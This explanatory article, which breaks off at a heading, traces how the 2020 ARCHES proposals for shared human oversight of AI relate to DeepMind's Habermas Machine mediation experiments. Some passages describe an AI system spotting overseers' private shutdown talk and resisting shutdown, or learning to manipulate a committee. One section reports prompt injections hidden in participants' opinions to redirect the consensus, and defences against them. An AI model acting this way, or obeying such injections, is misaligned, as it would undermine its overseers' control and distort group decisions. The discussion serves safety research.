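# AI Mediation of Group Disagreement and the 2020 ARCHES Proposals for Shared Oversight of AI

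## What ARCHES asked for when several people oversee one AI system

AI mediation of group disagreement is the use of an AI system to help people who disagree reach something they can all accept, such as a written statement, a shared estimate or a plan. The best-known AI mediator, which DeepMind described in 2024, drafts statements for groups of citizens to endorse. Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal had asked for tools of this kind in their 2020 paper, ARCHES. They wanted rival companies and governments to be able to oversee powerful AI together, because they thought joint oversight could make a catastrophe less likely.

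Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described 29 numbered Directions for AI research and considered how each might lower the risk of human extinction. They sorted the Directions by how many humans delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it. The four categories are single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi delegation, with the number of humans given first. In multi/single delegation, several principals delegate to one AI system. A principal is a person or institution that the system acts for and that has a say in what it does. A company or ministry counts as one principal as long as it acts as a single unit. Directions 22, 23 and 24 concern how to instruct a system when its principals disagree.

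Critch and Krueger expected this situation to arise soon after any success with a single user. Outsiders will want a share in controlling a powerful system. Its makers may also disagree among themselves, particularly if they never quite expected to succeed and so never settled what to do with the result. It is less clear whether people will then need new technology to cope. The Montreal Protocol is grounds for optimism, since governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. A more worrying precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms sent the US stock market into a sudden, unplanned plunge. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which precedent will hold, but argued that it would be prudent to work on the technical problems in advance.

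In a follow-up essay, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch argued that progress in making one system obey one person may do harm, because it speeds up deployment and leaves less time for international treaties. He gave preference learning (teaching a system what a person wants) 1 out of 10 for its help to existential safety and computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) 7 out of 10, though he called the scores entirely subjective. He thinks technical work matters because a company can easily dismiss a government's demand as impossible if the algorithms for meeting it are ten years away, which is harder to do once they exist.

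The problem is still open. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, names the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as principals whose interests may conflict, and treats whose interests come first as partly a governance question. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) lists resolving such conflicts as a direction for future work.

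### Predicting what a committee would decide

Direction 22, "modeling human committee deliberation", involves predicting where a committee's discussion will lead. Critch and Krueger compare this to part of a chief executive's job. A good chief executive considers what each shareholder wants, how large each shareholding is, and how opinions will shift once the shareholders meet. An AI system would need to make similar predictions because its instructions are brief. A committee that tells a system to distribute electricity fairly has left out most of what "fairly" involves, and the system could fill the gaps by estimating what the committee would have decided in a much longer meeting. The same model might also predict what would happen if one member considered leaving to build a competing system, or how much risk the committee would tolerate if it looked at a decision more closely.

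ARCHES proposes taking an existing model of how several agents interact, fitting its parameters to the committee's observed behaviour, and using the fitted model to predict the committee's future opinions. A model of coordination might be enough if the members share a goal, but if they want different things, the model has to represent a negotiation. In 2020 Critch and Krueger found little formal work on spoken negotiation among more than two parties, so they suggested drawing on two-party models. They also conceded that a system may not need to model the committee's deliberations, just as one can sometimes serve one person without modeling how that person deliberates.

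ARCHES warns of manipulation as a side effect. Someone with a model that predicts how a committee will respond to an argument could deliberately use it to find which argument, put to which member, would change the outcome. A system could also gradually learn to manipulate the committee by learning which phrasings get approval.

Direction 22 also conflicts with Direction 21, "privacy for operating committees", which aims to let overseers discuss an AI system without the system having access to the discussion. A member who suspects that the system is misaligned and should be shut down has a reason to keep quiet if the proposal might fail and the system might detect it and make a later shutdown harder. Besides ordinary security, Critch and Krueger suggest designing the system to behave the same way whether or not it has seen the private discussion, using methods from research on preventing algorithms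 from discriminating by race or sex. However, if the system never acts on leaked information, nobody may notice the leaks.

ARCHES left the conflict between the two Directions unresolved, calling it a "potentially important meta-problem". A committee could perhaps let the system learn from discussions of ordinary business and withhold only discussions of the system itself. But a system good enough to help with ordinary business would presumably predict the withheld discussions fairly well too.

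### Settling disputes about facts

Direction 23, "moderating human belief disagreements", aims to help the overseers of an AI system, or of some other high-impact process, resolve disputes about what is true or likely, as opposed to what people want. Critch and Krueger give the example of someone organising a workshop. Three invitees wrongly believe that the venue is hard to reach by car, so the organiser mentions the short taxi ride in the announcement. Then two invitees disagree about whether the date clashes with a conference. The organiser does not know either, and asks both to check with the conference's organisers. A moderator can therefore help to resolve a dispute without knowing the answer, provided it can work out where the answer might be found.

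Critch described a harder case to the podcast host Daniel Filan (2020). Two people argue about whether the public should have privacy from AI systems. They eventually find that they disagree about a prediction. One thinks that people without such privacy will end up distressed, and the other thinks they will not. They go home still disagreeing, never having learned that only one of them counts mild agitation as distress. Critch says that, in his experience, talking longer can always uncover this kind of confusion or a difference in information, but he offers no other evidence. If he is even mostly right, patient questioning would resolve many disputes that look hopeless, and a machine could provide it cheaply.

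Critch and Krueger considered larger disputes. In one scenario, two AI developers each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. A trusted third party helps them agree in advance on who would probably win a race, and they merge their efforts, giving the likely winner slightly more influence. In another, the service detects that an overseer's conflict of interest may be biasing that person's estimate of a risk, and suggests further reflection or recusal.

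As starting points, ARCHES names theorems about how idealised reasoners come to agree by exchanging information, and experiments in which James Fishkin and Robert Luskin had human moderators guide ordinary citizens through structured deliberation. Critch and Krueger hoped that Direction 4, "AI-assisted deliberation", would help automate such procedures. Direction 4 itself is about helping one person think through information and reach a decision which that person endorses on reflection, if necessary with arguments too complex to discover alone. ARCHES compares this person to a busy executive, who decides better with good advisers but is also vulnerable to them. The evidence in 2020 was thin. Conversational programs that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy had reduced some symptoms of distress, compared with reading an e-book or waiting for a therapist, and a small research group, Ought,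 had begun to test a method for breaking hard questions into easier ones. Critch and Krueger worried that people who rely on such help might trust one another less, and that nobody yet had a workable definition of "misleading" by which to judge an assistant.

Going from one person to several can change people's incentive to be honest. A person consulting an adviser alone usually gains by telling the adviser everything. But in the merger scenario, where two companies are in a race, each side's influence depends on how likely it was to win, so both have a motive to exaggerate their progress.

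The main risk ARCHES raises for Direction 23 is groupthink, where members shift their judgement towards the group's prevailing view whether or not it is right. A service that promotes agreement more strongly than truth could leave an institution's members sharing a delusion. Critch and Krueger add that the underlying research is "dual purpose", because understanding how people change their minds will also help anyone who wants to change them dishonestly.

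### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on the facts

Direction 24, "resolving planning disagreements", is about helping people find a plan they will carry out together even though their beliefs or values still differ after discussion. In Critch and Krueger's example, company directors reach an impasse over priorities, and the firm may split or close. If the chief executive can devise a plan that partly addresses each director's concerns, the firm carries on even though the directors still disagree. Standard company bylaws play a similar role, since people who may later disagree use them to agree at the start on how to run the firm and how a director can leave.

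Critch told Filan that whether a party accepts such a plan depends on what it would do if the talks failed, which negotiators call its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Nobody knows exactly how attractive the other side's alternative is. So if a plan could be made better for one party without making it worse for the other, leaving it unimproved needlessly risks that the first party will walk away. On this view, making such improvements raises the odds that people cooperate at all. Critch acknowledged that this can conflict with fairness, since a person may sign up only because of a mistaken belief about how the plan will turn out.

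For conflicts of preference, Critch and Krueger suggest that the AI system could pursue a weighted combination of what the principals want. For conflicts of belief, they point to a theorem by Critch and Stuart Russell on plans that each party considers efficient according to its own beliefs. They also warn that principals may hide their disagreements for fear of upsetting one another, or hide their uncertainty for fear that someone will exploit it. Some auctions have rules under which honest bidders never regret their bids, and similar rules might reward principals for speaking openly. Another option is to let each principal confide in the system privately.

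Confiding in the system would take a lot of trust. It also has a drawback that Critch and Krueger do not discuss, which is that a principal who cannot see what the others told the system cannot fully check why it proposed a given plan. In his follow-up essay, Critch calls it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice for future AI systems to solve, because people would then be less able to tell whether the answers were reasonable.

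ARCHES again lists manipulation as a side effect, and adds that people's beliefs could grow less accurate over the years. People often settle factual questions because they cannot act together until they do, and that incentive weakens if a machine can always find a plan that works around the dispute. Direction 24 could therefore undercut Direction 23, since overseers who can get a workable plan without finding out who is right have less use for a service that settles factual disputes.

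### The four Objectives

The reasons for wanting all this are in four Objectives, which Critch and Krueger number 7.1 to 7.4.

Objective 7.1, facilitating collaborative governance, is to make it easier for diverse principals to oversee powerful AI together. ARCHES defines collaboration narrowly, as the exchange of reliable information and of commitments, so a joint statement that conveys neither does not qualify. A committee drawn from several institutions should take fewer accidental risks, because its members pool what they know, and fewer deliberate ones, because aims they all share, such as survival, gain weight relative to aims that only one member has. But when institutions collaborate, one institution's failure can cause another's, their operations can become entangled, and they may collude against the public. Collaboration might weaken groupthink by exposing each institution to outsiders,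 or strengthen it by merging the institutions into one large group that thinks alike.

Objective 7.2 is avoiding races by sharing control. If only the owner of a powerful system has a say in it, everyone else has a reason to race to build their own. A system that takes in the beliefs and values of several users weakens that reason. Critch and Krueger note that antitrust law may be an obstacle, because competing companies that share control of their main product may violate it.

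Objective 7.3, reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking, is based on the observation that a group will sometimes risk everyone's safety for something only that group cares about. For example, a government might accept some risk of extinction to advance its political agenda. A second government with a different agenda would share the danger and gain nothing, so it would have every reason to object if it shared oversight of the system. But adding a second member to a committee does little to restrain the first if both would benefit from taking the same risk, such as launching early. Adding members can also make things worse, as Critch and Krueger acknowledge, when each assumes that another is looking after the risk that worries them all. One measure they suggest is to let every member of a diverse committee start a shutdown.

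Objective 7.4 concerns existential safety systems, which are organisations of people, software or both whose main purpose is to protect the public from extinction-scale dangers. One might watch the world's factories for signs that some group could soon easily build a destructive technology. Others might forecast dangerous inventions, warn of conflicts between states or between companies, or issue shutdown commands to AI systems. An organisation with such powers would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, so countries would press for a share in running it. If they could not agree on terms, it might never be built.

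### From a settled dispute to a lower risk of catastrophe

Suppose two companies are each building a powerful AI system, and each thinks the other is reckless. An AI mediator helps them settle who is right or, if it can't, finds a plan that both prefer to working alone. They then build one system together, and both have a say in it. As Critch told Filan, "if you can share things, you don't have to fight over them". Because each company is assured a say, it gains less by being first, so there is less pressure to race.

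Companies in less of a hurry can spend more on safety. Critch and Krueger argue that a race makes several kinds of accident more likely. Developers may not notice how powerful their system has become, or that it is misaligned, and they may fail to stop an unauthorised release because good security is hard to build quickly. The outcome Critch and Krueger fear most is the deployment of "misaligned prepotent AI", meaning AI that changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has, that no group of humans could stop, and that creates conditions humans cannot survive. Joint oversight also makes that outcome less likely because each company can object to risks the other wants to take.

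The weakest step is probably the one from agreeing on facts to sharing control. Settling a question of fact gives nobody a reason to share control unless the answer favours sharing. If the mediator convinces both companies that one of them is far ahead, the leader may conclude that it needs no partner. Critch and Krueger offer the likely winner only slightly more influence than the loser, a bargain that is attractive mainly when the race looks close. Sharing also restrains only the companies that take part, so a third company can keep racing. According to the Future of Life Institute's show notes for a 2020 interview, Critch thinks existential risk is most likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems and many competing parties. One shared system would help with that to the extent that it replaces several rival ones.

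Filan asked Critch whether the existing theory of group decisions had done much to foster cooperation, and Critch answered that in a sense it had not. He said that leading game theorists of the Cold War, including Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling, had seriously tried to devise protocols for nuclear disarmament and had admitted failure, but he wanted researchers to try again.

An agreement also has to hold after the parties have made it. Direction 25, "shareable execution control", aims to give each principal control over some part of a system's operation. The simplest version is a program that will not run until several people have entered their passwords. A more ambitious one splits a trained AI system into components that different principals keep. Critch and Krueger imagine two institutes, each nervous about the other's plans, that trade some direct control over each other's use of a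 new technology. They caution that anyone able to threaten to shut down a system on which society depends has a power that invites abuse. Principals who distrust the system or one another may also halt it so often that it is not worth sharing, one problem they expect progress on Directions 23 and 24 to ease.

### Four questions for later systems

A system can do everything that Directions 22 to 24 describe without affecting any of the steps that follow. For example, a program that helps neighbours agree on where to put a cycle lane performs the task that Critch and Krueger wanted a system to do, but that alone does not serve the safety purpose they wanted it done for. Four questions distinguish performing the task from serving the purpose.

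1. Does the system perform the task? It should predict a committee's decisions, help people resolve a dispute about facts, or find a plan that they accept while still disagreeing. Producing text that reads like a compromise is not enough.
2. Are its users principals with authority over an AI system and something to lose? Volunteers in an experiment can give way at no cost. A company or a government may bluff, withhold what it knows or walk out, and a method that works on volunteers may fail on it.
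3. Did anyone measure progress on one of the four Objectives? Relevant results would include rivals exchanging reliable information or binding commitments, developers postponing a release, or a joint committee turning down a risk that one of its members would have taken alone.
4. Did anyone test for the side effects? For manipulation, this means checking whether the system can steer a group towards a conclusion that its operator prefers. For groupthink, it means using questions with known answers and seeing whether the group moved towards the right one. The slow loss of accuracy would show up only in groups that use a system for a long time.

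A later work counts as follow-through if it does what ARCHES asked for, whether or not its authors had read ARCHES. Critch and Krueger expected researchers to take up many of the 29 Directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety.

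## DeepMind's mediator experiments, 2022 to 2024

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its mediator in two stages and described them in papers from 2022 and 2024. Its researchers trained language models to read a small group's conflicting opinions and write a group statement, a short text that the members could jointly endorse. The groups discussed British politics and had no say over any AI system, but the papers contain some of the most careful measurements of how an AI mediator affects disagreement.

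### The 2022 forerunner

Developers in 2022 usually trained language models to please a generic user, as though everyone wanted the same thing. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked instead whether a model could write something that people with different views would all approve of. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, sorted them into 746 small groups, and had each person write a short opinion on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, turned each group's opinions into 16 candidate statements. A second model, called a reward model, estimated how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, given what that member had written. The system then combined the estimates with this formula and sent the highest-scoring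 candidate back to the group:

$$W = \left(\frac{s_1^{1-k} + s_2^{1-k} + \dots + s_n^{1-k}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-k)}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the predicted agreement scores of the $n$ members, and $k$ sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. With $k = 0$ the formula is a plain average. As $k$ grows, the least satisfied members count for more, and in the limit only the least satisfied member counts. Bakker and colleagues mostly used the average. They also tried the other settings and found no reliable difference in the average agreement or in the agreement of the strongest dissenter.

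Participants preferred these statements to those of the same language model without the extra training more than 70% of the time. They also preferred the best machine statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, but this was an easy comparison because the members had written their opinions without trying to find a compromise. The rounds in which the group started out divided, about half of the total, provide better evidence. In 40.8% of those, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

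The system's statements depended on what particular members had written, and were not just pleasant prose that anyone would accept. Bakker and colleagues showed this by secretly leaving some members' opinions out of the input. Those members agreed less with the resulting statements than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same.

One of the published examples is about lowering speed limits. Two people were broadly content with the current limits, and a third wanted lower ones to cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. The machine-written statement described the current limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement and teaching drivers about fuel and pollution. It included some of the dissenter's reasons but left out the demand for lower limits. Bakker and colleagues warned that someone could present such a text as a unanimous view,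 or use it to justify a decision the group never approved. They added that they had not trained the model to be factually accurate.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Two years later, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) replaced the averaging formula with an election, added a round of criticism, and tested the result against human mediators. They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, by their summary, held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

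The machine works as a "caucus mediator", which collects each person's views privately before it makes a proposal. Critch and Krueger had suggested letting each principal confide in the system this way. Members of a group, usually five, each spend five minutes writing an opinion, on average 65 words long. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla uses all the opinions to generate 16 candidate statements.

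The next part is the personalised reward model, a smaller version of Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters. It takes in the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and outputs a number $r$ for how much that member should like that statement. Tessler and colleagues trained it on real rankings by earlier participants. They adjusted it until the gap between the numbers for two statements, $a$ and $b$, matched how often people chose one over the other, according to the Bradley-Terry formula:

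$$P(\text{member prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

A member should be equally likely to prefer either of two statements with equal numbers, and should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time if the numbers differ by 1. Sorting the 16 candidates by their numbers gives a predicted ranking for each member. The machine treats these rankings as equally weighted ballots in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the procedure to get several winners to show the group. In the virtual citizens' assembly described below, there were four winners, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the assembly's data.

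The members then rate and rank these statements themselves, and their rankings decide a winner under the same election rules. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine generates revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank the new statements. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised winner. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

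*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the design to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. Its weakness is that the votes are only predictions. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, for example, it will cast the wrong votes for them. The follow-up proposes showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

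In 2024, Tessler and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose Google model that they prompted but did not retrain, predicted people's rankings less well than the small, specialised reward model. This result is weak evidence about how the far stronger models of 2026 would perform.

### One election worked by hand

Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16, and the machine has three candidate statements. The table shows invented predictions of how much each person would agree with each statement, on a scale of 1 to 7.

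| Member | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 | Try 16 in local elections first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Bill | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Carol | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Dan | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ellen | 1 | 7 | 4 |

If only first choices counted, the local trial would come last, with one vote against two for each of the others. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Carol, Dan and Ellen prefer the trial to lowering the age everywhere, so the trial wins that contest 3–2. Ann, Bill and Carol prefer it to keeping the age at 18, so it wins that one 3–2 as well. Having beaten both rivals, it wins the election. (Sometimes no statement beats all the others. The method then also counts indirect victories, where one statement beats a second that beats a third, and rates each such chain by its narrowest win.)

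Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-copies do not split the vote. Suppose the machine had also produced a reworded version of "keep it at 18", and Dan ranked one version first while Ellen ranked the other first. On first choices alone, lowering the age to 16 would then lead, although nobody had changed their mind. In the paired contests, the trial would still beat every rival.

The example also shows why a ranking can be safer than the average that Bakker and colleagues used. The trial has the highest average, 4.8, followed by keeping the age at 18 with 4.6. Suppose Ellen writes so angrily that the model lowers its prediction of her agreement with the trial from 4 to 2. The trial's average falls to 4.4, and her favourite, keeping the age at 18, wins. In the ranked election, her anger would not change the result, because the trial would still be her second choice. Tessler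 and colleagues write in their 2026 article that averaging may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option.

### Human mediators came close

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of up to six, 439 people in total, and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each one that the group preferred. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated them higher for quality.

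The machine's statements averaged 126 words against 105, and participants tended to favour longer texts. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. A panel of 155 people from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to push the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues nonetheless list "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages in their article's summary.

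The 5,734 participants that the abstract mentions next to the finding that people preferred the machine are the total for the whole project, not just the comparison behind that finding. The human mediators were amateurs, so nobody knows how the machine would do against a professional. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale. The machine takes seconds to do what takes a person minutes, and in 2026 they wrote that human mediators can compete in groups of five but could not possibly combine a thousand opinions.

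Scale would matter much less for joint oversight of AI. A handful of companies and governments could afford an excellent human mediator, and in small groups the machine was only slightly better than an amateur. Their reason for using it would have to be speed or, if they trusted whoever ran it, confidentiality.

### How far opinions moved

A group can endorse a statement without anyone changing their mind, so Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their position on each question before and after the session. They calculated "group agreement" as the gap between the percentages on each side. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60, and an evenly split group scores 0.

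In three sets of groups, with 1,692 people altogether, this score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. These rises are modest, since a group of five that goes from a 3–2 split to 4–1 raises its score by 40 points. The average would rise by eight points if one person joined the majority in one of every five groups and nobody else changed sides. Still, many groups were already close to agreement, and in the first set the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

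Participants' own reports are consistent with this. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the better expression of their current view. Apparently, many people found that the group's text put their existing view better than they had, or at least included enough of it.

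Tessler and colleagues also tested whether reading other people's opinions would have the same effect without a mediator. They recruited another 372 people, who read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement within these groups did not change. The comparison is imperfect because these participants also skipped the critique stage and so had less to do. But the groups with human mediators skipped it too, and their opinions did converge.

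In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that members' views converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They concluded that the effect may come from the method of private mediation rather than anything special about the machine. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the supplementary materials, also reports that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did. Reading a proposed text that takes in several positions seems to shift people's views, whoever wrote the text.

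### The pull of the majority

A mediator that maximises endorsement could simply side with the majority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. Where people's written opinions fell on the line correlated with the positions they had reported (0.64, where 1 would be perfect), so the measure is informative but rough.

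On average, 29% of the members of a divided group were in the minority, and the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Presumably the first statement favoured the majority, the minority objected, and the machine revised the statement towards the minority's view. Members still preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. To check whether people simply prefer whatever they see last, the researchers ran a further test in which 245 people compared revisions that took account of their critiques with statements that ignored them. Participants ranked the real revisions higher.

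Although the text moved towards the minority, participants more often moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not shift further towards the majority, so repeated exposure to those statements is probably not the cause.

These data cannot show whether the majority had better arguments or people conformed because they were outnumbered, which is the groupthink that ARCHES warned about. The questions had no known right answers. The 2026 article cites surveys in which participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This suggests that overt pressure was rare, but people do not always notice when they are conforming.

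### The virtual citizens' assembly

Tessler and colleagues recruited most of their participants through an online work platform. To test whether the results would hold for a better cross-section of the public, they asked the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. Only these 200 of the 5,734 participants were representative, but *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI tools for deliberation, describes all 5,734 as representative.

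Participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Group agreement rose about as much as before. The shared questions let the researchers check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and the groups did so on five of the nine. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three shifts (towards encouraging national pride, a higher minimum wage and reaching net zero), and views on Brexit did not change.

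When groups that never met all shift the same way, the cause may be good arguments common to the groups or bias in the mediator they shared. Tessler and colleagues looked for bias by checking whether people shifted more in groups where the machine's statements leaned further towards "yes" than the members' opinions did, and found no significant link. Because the test compares groups with one another, it could miss a slant that was the same in every group. This limitation matters for the concern about manipulation raised in ARCHES, because an operator who wanted to steer a committee would presumably push in the same direction every time.

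### What the experiments left out

The machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that its statement may be ill-informed if participants are. In 2026 they explained that they had deliberately left the quality of information out of the original design to concentrate on combining opinions fairly. Real citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts, but this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage. The experiments therefore offer little for Direction 23, which concerns settling disputes about facts. They are closer to Direction 24, which concerns plans that people can accept while still disagreeing, but a statement of shared opinion does not commit anyone to carrying out a plan.

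More importantly for ARCHES, the participants' agreements did not govern an AI system or anything else. Participants could endorse a statement about the minimum wage without having to pay it, but a company that agreed to share control of its main product would have to accept the consequences.

Tessler and colleagues see this gap. In 2024 they named contracts and diplomatic negotiations among the possible uses. In 2026 they discussed nation-states using a mediator to agree on the text of international regulations, but called the idea speculative. The parties would first have to agree to use AI, and might leave the details of high-stakes agreements to ordinary negotiators. They also left open whether people would take part in good faith when real political stakes were involved, and who should train and run such a system. The second question would be awkward among rival AI developers, because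 a mediator from DeepMind would belong to one of the parties.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

In 2025 two critics drew on Habermas's own writings to criticise the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that Habermas never treated agreement as the goal of deliberation. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their will, but a discussion that ends in disagreement has not failed. On this reading, the Habermas Machine cannot produce the conclusion that two positions are irreconcilable. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks that AI can help deliberation but questions the kind of agreement produced by a system that generates consensus. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's argument as the view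 that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their positions by talking to one another.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants do too little. They write twice and vote twice, always alone, and never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. The machine selects the text that best satisfies their existing preferences, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they ought to prefer. This objection seems partly right. Participants could not ask each other questions, but they did change their views, and they wrote their critiques in response to a text that contained other people's ideas. Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine's standard of fairness is utilitarian applies better to the averages used in 2022 than to the election that replaced them.

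Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, makes a related criticism in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect the people they disagreed with. He worries that the result is a "consensus machine" that finds wording everyone can accept without addressing the underlying conflict. Trust matters even more for ARCHES than for a discussion of the minimum wage, because institutions that share control of a system must rely on one another long after they agree on a text.

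The designers had anticipated some of this. In 2024 they wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it fairly records a "settled disagreement". In a fuller answer in January 2026, they defined common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe them. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give a later vote or negotiation a starting point. The machine's texts are proposals, and people remain free to reject them. The designers concede that private mediation does little to build trust, and that without trust a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice.

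This answers the charge that the machine cannot express disagreement, but it does not change what the machine optimises. A statement that names an awkward dispute will win only if members are expected to prefer it to one that glosses over the dispute. According to the 2026 article, optimising for endorsement in larger groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance. Two rival AI developers could both endorse a promise to develop AI "responsibly" without changing what they do.

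Zaghouani proposes some remedies. Every statement would include a line naming the conflicts that remain, and the system would link each clause to the contributions behind it, so that people could challenge a clause that misrepresents them. The links would also make private mediation easier to check. Participants would have a veto. Nobody has tested this design yet.

### Dishonest input

The machine treats participants' written opinions as sincere. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that participants could distort the result by misstating their opinions, and that some might learn to do this through repeated use, even without understanding how the system works.

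The voting-age example shows one way a participant could gain by misstating her preferences. Ellen wants to keep the age at 18, and she prefers a local trial to lowering the age everywhere. Suppose she writes as though the trial were her last choice, and the reward model predicts her ranking accordingly. Lowering the age everywhere now beats the trial 3–2, keeping it at 18 beats lowering it 3–2, and the trial still beats keeping it at 18 by 3–2. Each statement has one win and one loss by the same margin, so the election is a three-way tie, and Ellen's first choice has a chance of winning when it would otherwise have lost. The real vote afterwards offers some protection, but only if the trial is still among the statements the group sees.

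A cruder method is to hide instructions to the language model inside an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. The hidden instructions can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. Their effectiveness depends on how the group's opinions are divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Gudiño-Rosero also developed defences that make the attacks less effective, including a program that detects them and further training of the model. Volunteers discussing childcare had little reason to try this, but a company negotiating over its most valuable product would have a strong one, and would employ people who know how language models fail.

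### Use since 2024

DeepMind released its questions, data and code, but an independent repeat of the main experiment with new participants is hard to find. Researchers have mostly reused DeepMind's data, as Gudiño-Rosero and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* do, or built related tools. The 2026 article mentions early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

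Governments have begun to try AI platforms for public deliberation, though not necessarily DeepMind's. Stanford researchers have piloted a separate system, DELiberationIO, with Washington, DC, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. The system is meant to help the city's government find out what residents want.

The most direct descendant is probably Habermolt, a public website where AI agents rank candidate statements on behalf of absent people. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), its builders, Low and Duys, reported that their ranking method always yields a winner, but often a bland statement that nobody objects to or can use. They also struggled to get people to come back and check what their agents had said for them. They believe people do not bother when the outcome will not change anything.

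## Simulating how a committee would deliberate

The Habermas Machine predicts how much each member of a group will like a statement. Direction 22 also included predicting what the members would say to one another and whose mind would change as a result, which the Habermas Machine does not do. In 2020, Critch and Krueger expected to make these predictions by fitting an existing model of interacting agents to a committee's behaviour.

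Language models have made it much easier to simulate a committee. A researcher can give several copies of a model different roles, let them argue in plain English and ask each one how it votes, without a formal theory of negotiation. To fit the simulation to real members, researchers now either describe each member in a prompt (career, known opinions, recent speeches) or fine-tune the model (train it further) on things that people wrote. A prompt takes little work and can rely on public information. But an agent given a central banker's biography may not react to an argument as the central banker would, so a simulation is worth little until someone has compared it with real decisions.

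A simulation may predict a committee's decision correctly without predicting its discussion. Suppose that three members of a five-person board favour releasing a new AI system and two want to delay. Only one member, who wants to delay, has seen the results of a failed safety test. Adding up the members' known views gives a 3–2 vote for release. But if she describes the test and two colleagues change their minds, the board votes 4–1 for delay. To predict that vote, a simulation would have to get right whether she speaks up, what she says and who believes her. Direction 22 depends on this harder kind of prediction.

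### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

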